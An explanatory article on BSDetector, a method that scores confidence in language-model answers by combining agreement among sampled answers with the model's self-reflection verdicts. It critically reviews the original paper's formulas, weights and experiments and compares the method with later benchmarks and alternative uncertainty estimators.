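# BSDetector: detecting wrong language-model answers by combining sampling consistency with self-reflection

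## How does BSDetector score an answer?

BSDetector estimates how far to trust an answer from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, by giving the answer a confidence score between 0 and 1. To compute the score, it asks the same model for several fresh answers, to see whether they agree with the original, and asks it twice to judge whether the original is correct. BSDetector needs only the text that the model returns, so it works on models that a developer can reach only through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another. Researchers call this a black-box method.

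BSDetector addresses the problem that language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. An invented date reads just like a real one, and according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), chatbots still encourage people to assume that a polished answer is correct. Part of the cause may be that most scoreboards rank models by accuracy. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explains, a model that guesses ranks higher on these scoreboards than one that admits uncertainty.

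Better models still have this problem. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a "hallucination rate" of 59% on factual questions at its maximum effort setting. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, a group that also includes partial answers and questions the model declined to answer. The model therefore got fewer than 59% of all the questions wrong.

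Language models write in small pieces of text called tokens and compute a probability for each possible next token. A run of improbable tokens can be a sign that the model is uncertain, but companies often don't share these probabilities. OpenAI's API did not return them for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove any request for them when a model reasons before answering, and reasoning cannot be switched off on GPT-6 Astra. The same may be true of Google's newer models. In a forum post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer reported getting no probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash had supplied them.

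BSDetector was an early attempt to do without them. Jiuhai Chen and Jonas Mueller, both at the software company Cleanlab (Chen also at the University of Maryland), posted the first version of their paper, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from Any Language Model* (Chen and Mueller, 2023), to the preprint server arXiv in August 2023 and revised it that October. The "BS" stands for "bad and speculative", their description of the answers they wanted to detect. The peer-reviewed version, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* (Chen and Mueller, 2024), followed in August 2024 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). It kept the scoring method and reported further uses for it. Their main experiments scored answers from Text-Davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI has long since replaced.

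### What the score is supposed to do

Chen and Mueller measure the quality of a confidence score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

Suppose three correct answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.6 and 0.3. In five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct one has the higher score. The exception is the pair with 0.4 for the correct answer and 0.6 for the wrong one. The AUROC is that fraction, five sixths, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and scores that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one would give 1.

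AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 0.83 if all five were halved. Calibration is a separate property, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If scores are calibrated, answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time, which would no longer hold if the scores were halved. Chen and Mueller present their AUROC results under a heading about calibration, which could confuse readers because a high AUROC doesn't show that scores are calibrated. BSDetector also doesn't adjust its scores to match observed accuracy. A user can send the lowest-scoring answers to a human reviewer, but has to choose the cutoff using their own data.

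### Collecting the answers

BSDetector scores the reliability of the answer that the user would have received anyway, called the reference answer. Its first step is to generate this answer by sending the model the user's unchanged prompt at temperature 0. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, and at 0 the model picks the most probable token at every step.

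Next the model answers the same question five more times, at temperature 1.0. Randomness alone gives limited variety, and raising the temperature further eventually produces nonsense, so Chen and Mueller also change the prompt for these five samples. They use chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In their template, the model gives an explanation with a step-by-step analysis, then the answer in a separate slot.

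Chen and Mueller also tried inserting made-up context and telling the model to answer as a particular persona, and they report that the chain-of-thought change worked best. The table they cite only compares the method with and without chain-of-thought prompting, so it doesn't show how the alternatives performed. Taking more samples (k in the paper) is better in principle, but they settled on five because going to ten brought little further gain on most of their datasets.

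The samples come from a prompt that asks for reasoning, while the reference answer comes from the user's original prompt. On an arithmetic problem, the reasoning may lead to a better answer. Disagreement between the samples and the reference answer can therefore mean either that the reasoning corrected a mistake or that the model's answers vary between attempts. This helps catch errors, but it also means that the result doesn't only measure how much the model's answers vary.

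The temperature settings are the most outdated part of the procedure. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature parameter under the same conditions as the token probabilities, and according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets temperature to anything but its default. On such models, the reference answer must also be generated at the default temperature, which makes it another random sample, whereas in 2023 it was nearly repeatable. The rest of the procedure can run as before, but the model's provider determines how much the samples vary.

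### Measuring agreement

BSDetector next calculates a number for how well the reference answer and the five samples agree. Chen and Mueller took the idea from self-consistency, a technique that samples several answers and picks the most common one. Counting identical answers works when they are numbers or letters, but not when they are free text, because two samples can agree completely and share hardly any words.

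Chen and Mueller decided against measuring similarity of meaning, for example by converting each answer to an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its content) and checking how close the embeddings are. Their reason was that such measures react to differences that have nothing to do with uncertainty. "The pancreas" and "the pancreas, a gland behind the stomach" differ in content, but a model that produces both has not changed its answer. Such measures can also miss contradictions. "The treaty was signed in 1848" and "the treaty was signed in 1849" are nearly the same sentence, but they cannot both be true.

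What matters is whether the answers contradict each other, so BSDetector hands the comparison to a natural language inference (NLI) model. This is a small classifier that reads two texts and gives the probabilities that one entails the other, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Chen and Mueller used an off-the-shelf model, DeBERTa-large, which is so much smaller than a large language model that its running cost hardly counts. Its output can depend on which text comes first. BSDetector therefore runs each pair in both orders and averages. If pᵢ is the probability of contradiction between sample i and the reference answer in one order, and p′ᵢ the probability in the other, the similarity is

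sᵢ = ½ [(1 − pᵢ) + (1 − p′ᵢ)]

With contradiction probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, for instance, sᵢ is 0.98.

Because the formula uses only the contradiction probability, a neutral verdict counts as agreement. Suppose a sample doesn't address the question and the classifier gives 85% to neutral, 10% to entailment and 5% to contradiction. Then sᵢ is 0.95, almost as high as for a sample that repeats the reference answer. The formula therefore avoids penalizing harmless variation, but it can also fail to penalize evasive samples.

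The classifier has another weakness, which Chen and Mueller point out themselves. It learned from a limited set of sentence pairs, and its contradiction estimates become unreliable when an answer is a single word, as in multiple-choice tests. They therefore add an exact-match term, rᵢ, which is 1 if the sample is identical to the reference answer and 0 if it is not. The two combine as

oᵢ = 0.8 sᵢ + 0.2 rᵢ

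and the average of the five oᵢ is the observed consistency, O. The 0.8 is a setting, called α in the later versions, and it should be higher the more one trusts the NLI model on the kind of text at hand. In the wandering sample above, the exact-match term gives back some of the lost caution: rᵢ is 0, so oᵢ comes to 0.76.

### Asking the model to check itself

Observed consistency, O, can be high even when the answer is wrong, because a model may give the same wrong answer every time. Chen and Mueller therefore added a second signal, the self-reflection certainty, S. They hoped that a model could detect flaws in a finished answer that it had missed while producing it.

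BSDetector's self-reflection step asks the model multiple-choice questions about the answer. The first prompt shows the model the original question and a "proposed answer" and offers three options: correct, incorrect, or "I am not sure". A second prompt repeats the question and the answer, asks "Are you really sure the proposed answer is correct?" and has the model choose again. In both prompts the model must write an explanation before it picks a letter, so the check involves some reasoning. Chen and Mueller switched to multiple choice after finding that asking for a rating from 0 to 100 tended to produce ratings above 90 whatever the answer. Ratings that vary so little cannot separate good answers from bad.

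A verdict of "correct" scores 1, "not sure" scores 0.5 and "incorrect" scores 0. S is the average of the two verdicts' scores, so it can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. S alone can't rank answers that share a value. The finer differences in the final score come from O.

Neither prompt identifies the proposed answer as the model's own. The template has a slot for an answer from a user or a language model, and the same wording could be used to check text from any source.

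### Combining the two signals

The final confidence score is a weighted average:

C = 0.7 O + 0.3 S

Multiplying out the weights gives 56% to the lack of contradiction, 14% to exact matches and 30% to the model's evaluation of its own answer. The health-care company CVS Health lists the same percentages in *BS Detector*, the documentation page for a version in its software library uqlm. However, that version takes all its samples from the same prompt, so it leaves out Chen and Mueller's chain-of-thought change.

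Later versions of the paper give backwards advice on adjusting the balance between O and S. The August 2023 version wrote the formula as C = (1 − w₂)O + w₂S, with w₂ at 0.3, and correctly advised a larger w₂ the more one trusts the model's self-reflection, since w₂ multiplies S. The October revision and the ACL version changed the formula to C = βO + (1 − β)S, which makes β 0.7, but kept the old advice and applied it to β. Raising β to 0.9 would cut the weight of S from 0.3 to 0.1. The ACL version also omits the numerical values of α and β, so someone working from it alone must choose them without correct guidance.

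Scoring an answer takes eight calls to the language model: one for the reference answer, five for the samples and two for the follow-up questions. The ten runs of the NLI model add almost nothing to the cost. The eight calls can cost more than eight times as much as the reference answer alone, especially if that answer is one word, because API providers usually charge by the amount of text and the other seven calls request a written explanation. The waiting time need not grow as much, because the samples do not depend on the reference answer. All six answers can be generated at once, and only the follow-up questions have to wait.

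Chen and Mueller illustrate the result with two trivia questions. ChatGPT correctly answered that the pancreas produces insulin, and BSDetector scored the answer at 0.839. ChatGPT also answered that the two stars on Syria's flag were red, although they were green on the flag of the time, and BSDetector scored this wrong answer at 0.209.

The paper does not break those scores down, so two invented cases illustrate the effect of the weights. In both, a sample that agrees with the reference answer has s = 0.98 and r = 1, so o = 0.984. A sample that contradicts it has s = 0 and r = 0.

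| | Invented case 1 | Invented case 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampled answers | All five agree | Three agree, two contradict |
| Observed consistency, O | 0.984 | 0.590 |
| Model's two verdicts | Incorrect, incorrect | Correct, correct |
| Self-reflection certainty, S | 0 | 1 |
| Confidence score, C | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The two scores are almost equal, although the cases are very different. In the first, the model gives the same answer every time and then rejects it twice. In the second, two of the five samples contradict the answer, but the model then approves it both times. An answer with full agreement and two approvals would score 0.99. Two rejections lower this score by 0.30, the most that self-reflection can subtract, and two contradicting samples lower it by about 0.28.

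Chen and Mueller added self-reflection to handle the first case, a wrong answer that the model repeats consistently. Even when self-reflection works perfectly, the score is still 0.69. If most correct answers to similar questions score above 0.9, this answer ranks near the bottom, and a reviewer who starts with the lowest scores will reach it early. But a user who accepts every answer above 0.5 will accept it.

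Long answers also change the range of possible scores, because two paragraphs sampled at temperature 1.0 will hardly ever match word for word. When none match, r is 0 for every sample, so O cannot exceed 0.8 and C cannot exceed 0.86. A threshold that suits one-word answers would be too strict for essays. However, the ACL version's appendix reports a confidence of 0.94 for a drafted legal clause several lines long. Unless the samples reproduced the clause exactly, Chen and Mueller must have used other weights for that demonstration or left out the exact-match term.

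## Does combining the two signals beat using either alone?

Combining the two signals beats using either alone in most tests, though by less than the first results suggest. In 2023, Chen and Mueller compared BSDetector with three simpler confidence scores, and it beat them on every dataset. But the simpler scores also lacked other parts of BSDetector, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead came from combining the two signals. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues tested this more directly on newer models in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026).

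### The 2023 experiment

Chen and Mueller used four sets of questions with known answers. GSM8K and SVAMP contain grade-school math word problems, CSQA (Commonsense Question Answering) has multiple-choice questions that require some everyday reasoning, and TriviaQA has open-ended trivia questions. A trivia answer can be right without matching the official one, so they also checked the TriviaQA answers by hand.

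The experiments include three baselines. Token likelihood is the answer's log-probability divided by the answer's length, and could be computed only for Text-Davinci-003. Temperature sampling measures how much samples drawn at temperature 1.0 contradict the reference answer. Self-reflection uses the self-reflection certainty, S, alone. The table gives the AUROC of each.

| Model | Dataset | BSDetector | Self-reflection | Temperature sampling | Token likelihood |
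| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text-Davinci-003 | GSM8K | 0.867 | 0.521 | 0.614 | 0.647 |
| | SVAMP | 0.936 | 0.619 | 0.653 | 0.668 |
| | CSQA | 0.743 | 0.539 | 0.540 | 0.490 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.828 | 0.653 | 0.769 | 0.708 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K | 0.951 | 0.831 | 0.660 | – |
| | SVAMP | 0.927 | 0.839 | 0.671 | – |
| | CSQA | 0.769 | 0.506 | 0.583 | – |
| | TriviaQA | 0.817 | 0.655 | 0.689 | – |

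With GPT-3.5 Turbo, BSDetector outperformed the best baseline by 0.088 (on SVAMP) to 0.186 (on CSQA). Self-reflection alone worked well on both math datasets but was close to chance on CSQA.

The most surprising result is in the top row. On GSM8K with Text-Davinci-003, temperature sampling scored 0.614 and self-reflection 0.521, both weak results, yet BSDetector scored 0.867. It would be surprising if combining two such weak signals produced that score, which suggests that another part of the method accounts for much of the improvement.

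### Where the gain came from

The temperature-sampling baseline leaves out self-reflection and two parts of observed consistency, the chain-of-thought prompt and the exact-match term. Going from this baseline to BSDetector therefore changes three things at once.

Chen and Mueller also ran BSDetector without chain-of-thought prompting, which helps separate the effects. The AUROC values below are for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

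| Dataset | Better single signal | Both signals, no chain of thought | Full BSDetector | Gain before chain of thought | Gain from chain of thought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 0.831 (self-reflection) | 0.837 | 0.951 | 0.006 | 0.114 |
| SVAMP | 0.839 (self-reflection) | 0.882 | 0.927 | 0.043 | 0.045 |
| CSQA | 0.583 (temperature sampling) | 0.665 | 0.769 | 0.082 | 0.104 |
| TriviaQA | 0.689 (temperature sampling) | 0.792 | 0.817 | 0.103 | 0.025 |

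The combination still beats the better single signal on all four datasets, but on GSM8K the margin is only 0.006, and almost all of BSDetector's lead there comes from chain-of-thought prompting. TriviaQA shows the opposite pattern. The gain before chain of thought isn't purely due to combining the signals, because it also includes the effect of the exact-match term, which seems to add 0.02 to 0.06, judging by Chen and Mueller's comparison of similarity measures.

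Chen and Mueller say chain-of-thought prompting helps by making the samples more varied. It may instead help by making them more accurate than the answer they were compared with. In the ACL version, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 47% of GSM8K questions correctly without chain-of-thought prompting and 71% with it. If so, low consistency would often mean that reasoning had corrected a mistake, and the user could have had the better answer by asking for reasoning from the start.

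This explanation fits GSM8K better than CSQA. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy on CSQA by only about two percentage points but added 0.104 to the AUROC, so greater variety may have mattered there. I expect a smaller gain from this source in models that now reason before every answer, because the reference answer benefits from reasoning too.

Chen and Mueller never tested full observed consistency without self-reflection, a comparison that would have shown directly what self-reflection adds. They fixed the weights at 0.7 and 0.3 without reporting a test of other values, and they don't report confidence intervals or the number of questions. If each dataset had 600 questions, as in their later test of automatic grading, an AUROC near 0.84 would have a standard error of roughly 0.017. The gain of 0.006 on GSM8K could then easily be due to chance, but gains of around 0.1 would be too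 large to explain that way.

The paper also doesn't compare the methods at equal compute. Chen and Mueller write that BSDetector outperforms temperature sampling even when the latter gets twice as many samples, but the table they cite only compares BSDetector with itself at five and ten samples. Doubling the samples raised its AUROC from 0.951 to 0.961 on GSM8K, from 0.927 to 0.937 on SVAMP and from 0.769 to 0.802 on CSQA. On TriviaQA it fell slightly, from 0.817 to 0.814, although they write that ten samples did better on every dataset.

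### A cleaner test on reasoning models

Del and colleagues tested three open models that write out long reasoning before they answer: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. They used about 13,600 questions from 17 tasks, three in mathematics, eight in other STEM subjects and six in what they call humanities, which includes law and business. They drew every sample from the same prompt, so they never used samples with reasoning to check an answer given without it.

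In each response the model gave an answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 100. Suppose three of five responses give the answer 42, with ratings of 95, 90 and 85, and the other two give different answers. Del and colleagues score the most common answer, 42, in three ways:

- Verbalized confidence is the average rating among the responses that gave this answer, here 0.90.
- Self-consistency is the share of responses that gave it, here 0.60.
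- The combined score is the plain average of the two, here 0.75.

To see how the scores improve with more samples, the researchers collected ten responses to every question. For a two-sample test, they randomly drew two of the ten for each question, calculated the AUROC over the whole task, and repeated this with fresh draws. Averaging over many draws reduces the effect of lucky samples. But every draw uses the same questions, so the reported margins of error don't cover the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

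The table gives the average AUROC, multiplied by 100.

| Subject | Samples | Verbalized confidence | Self-consistency | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 2 | 73.4 | 70.6 | 84.2 |
| | 8 | 81.4 | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| STEM | 2 | 75.8 | 66.6 | 80.2 |
| | 8 | 78.3 | 75.5 | 82.0 |
| Humanities | 2 | 70.4 | 63.3 | 74.9 |
| | 8 | 72.6 | 71.3 | 77.0 |

With equal numbers of samples, the combined score, averaged over the three models, beat both single signals in all 17 tasks. This is the best evidence that the combination itself helps. Individual models did not always follow this pattern. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss-20b scored 82.0 with verbalized confidence alone at eight samples and 81.3 with both signals.

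Del and colleagues put more emphasis on a stronger result, that two samples using both signals beat eight using either one alone. This holds for the average of each subject group and for 14 of the 17 tasks. On the other three, eight samples using one signal did better. That signal was verbalized confidence on GPQA Diamond (80.8 against 80.3), and self-consistency on law (66.8 against 65.4) and AIME, a set of 60 competition math problems (90.0 against 89.5).

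AIME also has a large influence on the mathematics average. On the other two math tasks, two samples with both signals beat eight samples of verbalized confidence by only 0.6 and 0.2 points, which is practically a tie. On AIME the lead was 7.8 points, but that figure is unreliable because gpt-oss-20b, with five samples, got 98% of the problems right, which leaves about one wrong answer to detect.

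The choice of prompt may also exaggerate the combination's advantage on math. The main experiments asked the model to reflect on its certainty, but in a separate comparison, simply asking for a confidence number scored about four points higher on math. Using that simpler request would have made verbalized confidence harder to beat, although Del and colleagues say the change doesn't affect their conclusions.

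The results from Del and colleagues support the idea behind BSDetector more than its exact formula, because their method differs from it. They take a numerical rating from the same response as the answer, instead of verdicts from follow-up calls. They also count exact matches instead of using an NLI model, and score the majority answer instead of a reference answer. Their method needs two calls for two samples, compared with BSDetector's eight, but exact matching would not work for essays.

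### Why the signals complement each other

Combining the signals helps partly because each one alone leaves many answers tied. With two samples, self-consistency is 1 if the answers match and 0.5 if they don't, so a wrong answer given twice gets the same score as a right answer given twice. If the model is less confident in the wrong answer, its self-reflection ratings break the tie. When a model rates almost every answer highly, agreement between samples can break ties in the same way.

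This would also explain why the weights hardly matter, since even a small weight is enough to break a tie. Del and colleagues varied the weight on self-consistency from 0 to 1 and found nearly the same AUROC across a wide middle range, with a drop only near the ends, where one signal disappears. This makes BSDetector's untested weight of 0.7 less of a concern, although its two signals use different scales from theirs.

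Del and colleagues also measured how similarly the two signals rank the questions, using Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. It was lowest in mathematics and with few samples, where combining also helped most. With more samples, the signals increasingly flagged the same questions, and each added less to the other. In mathematics, the combined score's lead over the better single signal fell from 10.8 points at two samples to 7.0 at eight. In the humanities it barely changed, from 4.5 to 4.4, so correlation can't fully explain how much combining helps.

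Long reasoning could make the second signal redundant, because a model may consider several answers before settling on one. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) found that forcing DeepSeek R1-32B to reason for longer made its stated confidence as effective as semantic entropy, a measure of how much sampled answers differ in meaning. In the models Del and colleagues tested, however, the signals still complemented each other after long reasoning.

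Self-assessment adds little if it always produces the same rating. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong. Averaging in a constant rating leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so the combined score would detect errors no better than agreement alone.

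### Other ways of combining them

Whether combining the signals helps also depends on the formula. Two months before BSDetector appeared, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tried weighting the model's votes by its stated confidence. They divided the total confidence of the samples that gave the chosen answer by the total confidence of all samples. If every sample agrees, the result is 1, however low the stated confidence, so the formula can't flag a mistake that the model repeats every time, which self-reflection was supposed to catch.

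With GPT-4 and five samples, this weighting beat agreement alone on five of six datasets. On business ethics questions, the AUROC (times 100) rose from 56.3 to 84.4. But on GSM8K it fell from 84.4 to 41.0, which is worse than chance. Both methods averaged 66.9 over the six datasets.

Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, applied the same weighting to Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. On GSM8K, the weighted score reached an AUROC of 0.736 or 0.775, depending on how they drew the samples, against 0.548 for a single confidence rating. They also measured agreement alone on two other datasets, where it did better than the weighted score. With separately drawn samples, agreement reached 0.758 against 0.746 on SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, and 0.793 against 0.690 on TriviaQA. The comparison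 isn't entirely fair, because the agreement score allowed for differences in wording, while the weighted score counted matching answers.

Rivera, Godbout and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation*, used a method closer to BSDetector's. They had GPT-4 rate the truth of short political statements, then combined each of six consistency measures with the model's rating of its own certainty, choosing the weights by cross-validation. Adding the self-rating reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy for all six measures. For the measure they recommend, the gap fell from 0.139 to 0.076. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between confidence and the actual outcome, got worse for three of the six, including the recommended one. Rivera and colleagues report no AUROC for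 the combined scores, so we can't tell from their test whether the combination better separated right answers from wrong ones.

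## How does BSDetector compare with other ways of estimating uncertainty?

How well BSDetector compares with other published methods depends heavily on the model and the task. In a large independent test from 2026, it was the best method for catching arithmetic mistakes when the model reasoned before answering, but it did little better than chance on trivia answers from two small models. Chen and Mueller's experiments can't settle the comparison, because two of their three baselines were simplified parts of BSDetector and they discussed four better-known alternatives without running them.

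### The methods that Chen and Mueller did not test

Suppose a model answers the same question six times. Four answers give the year 1848, one gives 1849 and one gives 1850.

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Two answers belong together if an NLI model finds that each entails the other. If P(C) is the share of answers in group C, the entropy is

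SE = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

The entropy is 0 when all the answers agree. Here it is 0.87, and the maximum for six answers is 1.79. The original version calculated the shares from token probabilities. A later version counts answers instead, so it needs only their text.

Deg and EigV, from Zhen Lin and colleagues, also need only text. They treat the answers as a network in which every pair has a link between 0 and 1, depending on how far an NLI model finds that the two agree. For m answers,

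Deg = 1 − (sum of all link strengths) / m²

where the sum counts each pair in both directions and each answer's link to itself. In the example the links add up to 18, so Deg is 0.5. EigV estimates how many different meanings the answers contain, using the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links. With clean groups it is simply the number of groups, here 3, and with partial agreement it can fall between whole numbers.

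SelfCheckGPT compares one target answer with several samples and averages the results, much like BSDetector's observed consistency but without the chain-of-thought prompt or the exact-match term. P(True) is closer to BSDetector's self-reflection. It shows the model its own answer and measures the probability the model assigns to that answer being true. This gives a finer scale than the five possible values of BSDetector's self-reflection score, but it requires token probabilities.

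Some of these methods score the question and others score a particular answer. Observed consistency is about 0.59 if the reference answer is 1848, because three of the other five answers agree with it, and 0 if the reference answer is 1849, because none do. Semantic entropy is 0.87 in both cases, so a user can't use it to choose among the six answers.

Chen and Mueller gave several reasons for leaving these methods out of their comparison, but not all of them are sound. They wrote that semantic entropy, P(True) and SelfCheckGPT all train additional models, and that Lin and colleagues' method depends on token probabilities. However, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes SelfCheckGPT as needing no extra training and classifies Lin and colleagues' measures, Deg and EigV, as black-box methods. Chen and Mueller could have run semantic entropy and P(True) on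 Text-Davinci-003, because they had its token probabilities and used them for their likelihood baseline. They also argued that carefully engineered prompts make some baselines hard to benchmark, and that beating every baseline wasn't their goal.

### An independent benchmark

Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods in all. They tested 16 of them, including BSDetector, on answers that models gave without reasoning first. They used four small models, Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and the far larger DeepSeek-V3. They reached DeepSeek-V3 through an API, which limited them to seven methods on that model. The questions came from TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The researchers then repeated the test on the four small models with chain-of-thought prompting.

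In their overall ranking for answers without reasoning, Deg and EigV came first. BSDetector was in the third tier, together with P(True) and a form of verbalized confidence. The table gives the AUROC, multiplied by 100, for BSDetector and Deg. EigV was always within 0.4 points of Deg.

| Dataset | Model | BSDetector, no reasoning | Deg, no reasoning | BSDetector, with reasoning | Deg, with reasoning |
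| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 72.3 | 69.9 | 65.5 | 84.4 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 76.0 | 75.7 | 77.3 | 88.2 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 45.0 | 81.4 | 54.1 | 81.2 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 52.8 | 83.6 | 52.9 | 85.6 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 58.2 | 57.3 | – | – |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-1.7B | 34.7 | 45.7 | 92.7 | 88.4 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 37.2 | 51.8 | 93.0 | 87.2 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.4 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 67.0 |
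| | Llama-3.2-3B | 51.4 | 67.1 | 89.0 | 82.2 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 81.0 | 68.5 | – | – |
| HumanEval | Qwen3-1.7B | 62.7 | 54.6 | 58.2 | 60.3 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 48.3 | 45.3 | 44.9 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.7 | 60.6 | 50.2 | 54.1 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 47.4 | 61.4 | 51.6 | 60.1 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 44.8 | 41.5 | – | – |

BSDetector had the higher AUROC in 12 of the 27 comparisons. The HumanEval figures have margins of error of about 3 to 5 points, so many of the differences there are too small to be meaningful.

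BSDetector's clearest win is on GSM8K with reasoning, where it had the highest AUROC on all four models. It led the next-best method by 2 to 6 points, although the lead on Llama-3.2-1B was close to the margin of error. Because the reference answers were also produced with reasoning, the lead can't come from comparing reasoned samples with an unreasoned answer, a mismatch that probably inflated the 2023 result on the same dataset. BSDetector's follow-up prompts may have helped by asking for an explanation, which lets the model redo the calculation. P(True), which normally asks for a verdict without an explanation, scored only 43 to 71.

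On trivia with reasoning, Deg won on every model, by 11 to 33 points. The Llama results are particularly odd because SelfCheckGPT, which measures nearly the same thing as observed consistency, scored 79.6 and 83.3 on the two Llama models without reasoning. Observed consistency makes up 70% of BSDetector's score, and adding a useless self-reflection signal for the other 30% should not reduce such a good ranking to chance. More likely, observed consistency failed, perhaps because the small Llama models didn't follow BSDetector's answer template.

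The results on GSM8K without reasoning are also hard to interpret. Qwen3-1.7B got only a few percent of the answers right, and BSDetector's AUROC of 34.7 means that it tended to rank those few below the wrong ones. The same model got about 70% of the questions right when it reasoned first, so chain-of-thought samples would usually have contradicted a wrong reference answer, and BSDetector should have scored well. The low score suggests that Ou and colleagues drew the samples without the chain-of-thought prompt, or that the comparison didn't isolate the final answers properly.

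BSDetector's AUROC varied more across datasets than Deg's on both Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3. It was steadier only on the Llama models, where it was consistently close to chance. These results only partly support the claim by Ou and colleagues that BSDetector and the two other self-evaluation methods gave steadier results across datasets.

### What the overall ranking measures

The overall ranking reflects calibration as well as error detection, because Ou and colleagues averaged seven metrics, three of which measure calibration. BSDetector doesn't try to adjust its calibration. On GSM8K with reasoning, for example, it separated Qwen3-1.7B's right and wrong answers better than Deg did, but the average gap between its confidence and the model's accuracy was 14 points, compared with 4 for Deg. That gap matters only to people who interpret the scores as probabilities.

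Two of the other metrics measure practically the same thing. As a user discards more and more low-confidence answers, one metric averages the accuracy of the remaining answers and the other averages their error rate. In the published tables, the two add up to about 100 for every method, so the ranking counts this result twice.

The self-evaluation methods also seem to have been tested on different answers. The figures for most methods suggest that Qwen3-4B got roughly 4% of GSM8K questions right without reasoning. At that accuracy, even a perfect ranking of the answers would score only about 17 on the metric that averages the accuracy of the remaining answers, but P(True) scored 38. The model must have got far more answers right in the run used for P(True), so P(True)'s place among the methods is unreliable.

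The ranking also leaves out DeepSeek-V3, the model most like those people use through an API. On that model, BSDetector had the highest AUROC of the seven methods on GSM8K, 81.0 against 69.0 for the runner-up, and was much better calibrated than Deg. It also came first on TriviaQA, but its lead was within the margin of error and no method did much better than chance. On HumanEval, BSDetector and five of the other six methods had AUROCs below 50. An NLI model trained on ordinary sentences is poorly suited to code, since two programs can look different and do the same thing.

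### Single scores and tuned ensembles

*UQLM* (2025) describes a CVS Health software library with four kinds of scorer: agreement between samples, token probabilities, verdicts from a model acting as judge, and ensembles of these. BSDetector is the default ensemble, which the library uses if the user doesn't choose any scorers.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, tested BSDetector's components individually, alongside other scorers and an ensemble with tuned weights. They don't give a separate result for BSDetector with its fixed weights. They took 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and had GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both long outdated, answer each question once and then 15 more times for comparison.

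They tuned the ensemble by searching for the weights that worked best on one part of the graded answers, then measured its performance on the rest. The table shows their results for Gemini. The F1 score combines the share of accepted answers that were correct with the share of correct answers that were accepted, so it tends to be higher on datasets where the model answers more questions correctly.

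| Dataset | Best agreement score | Best judge | Tuned ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSQA | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AI2-ARC (science questions) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| SVAMP | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

BSDetector's contradiction measure was the best agreement score on CSQA and GSM8K, and semantic entropy was the best on the other four datasets. The tuned ensemble beat the best agreement score only on GSM8K. This comparison is a little unfair to the ensemble, because nobody knows in advance which single score will be best, and the ranking changed a lot between datasets. Still, the result suggests that careful weighting adds little when one of the signals is weak. Bouchard and Chauhan also tried combining the scores with logistic regression, which did worse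 than most of the single scores.

The judge was the weak signal here. On SVAMP, the better of the two judges had an AUROC of only 0.51, while Chen and Mueller's self-reflection had reached 0.839 on the same dataset with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The studies used different models, but they also used different prompts. Chen and Mueller asked for two verdicts with explanations, while Bouchard and Chauhan asked for a single verdict and told the model to write nothing else. Bouchard and Chauhan's results are therefore evidence against quick verdicts more than against self-reflection in general.

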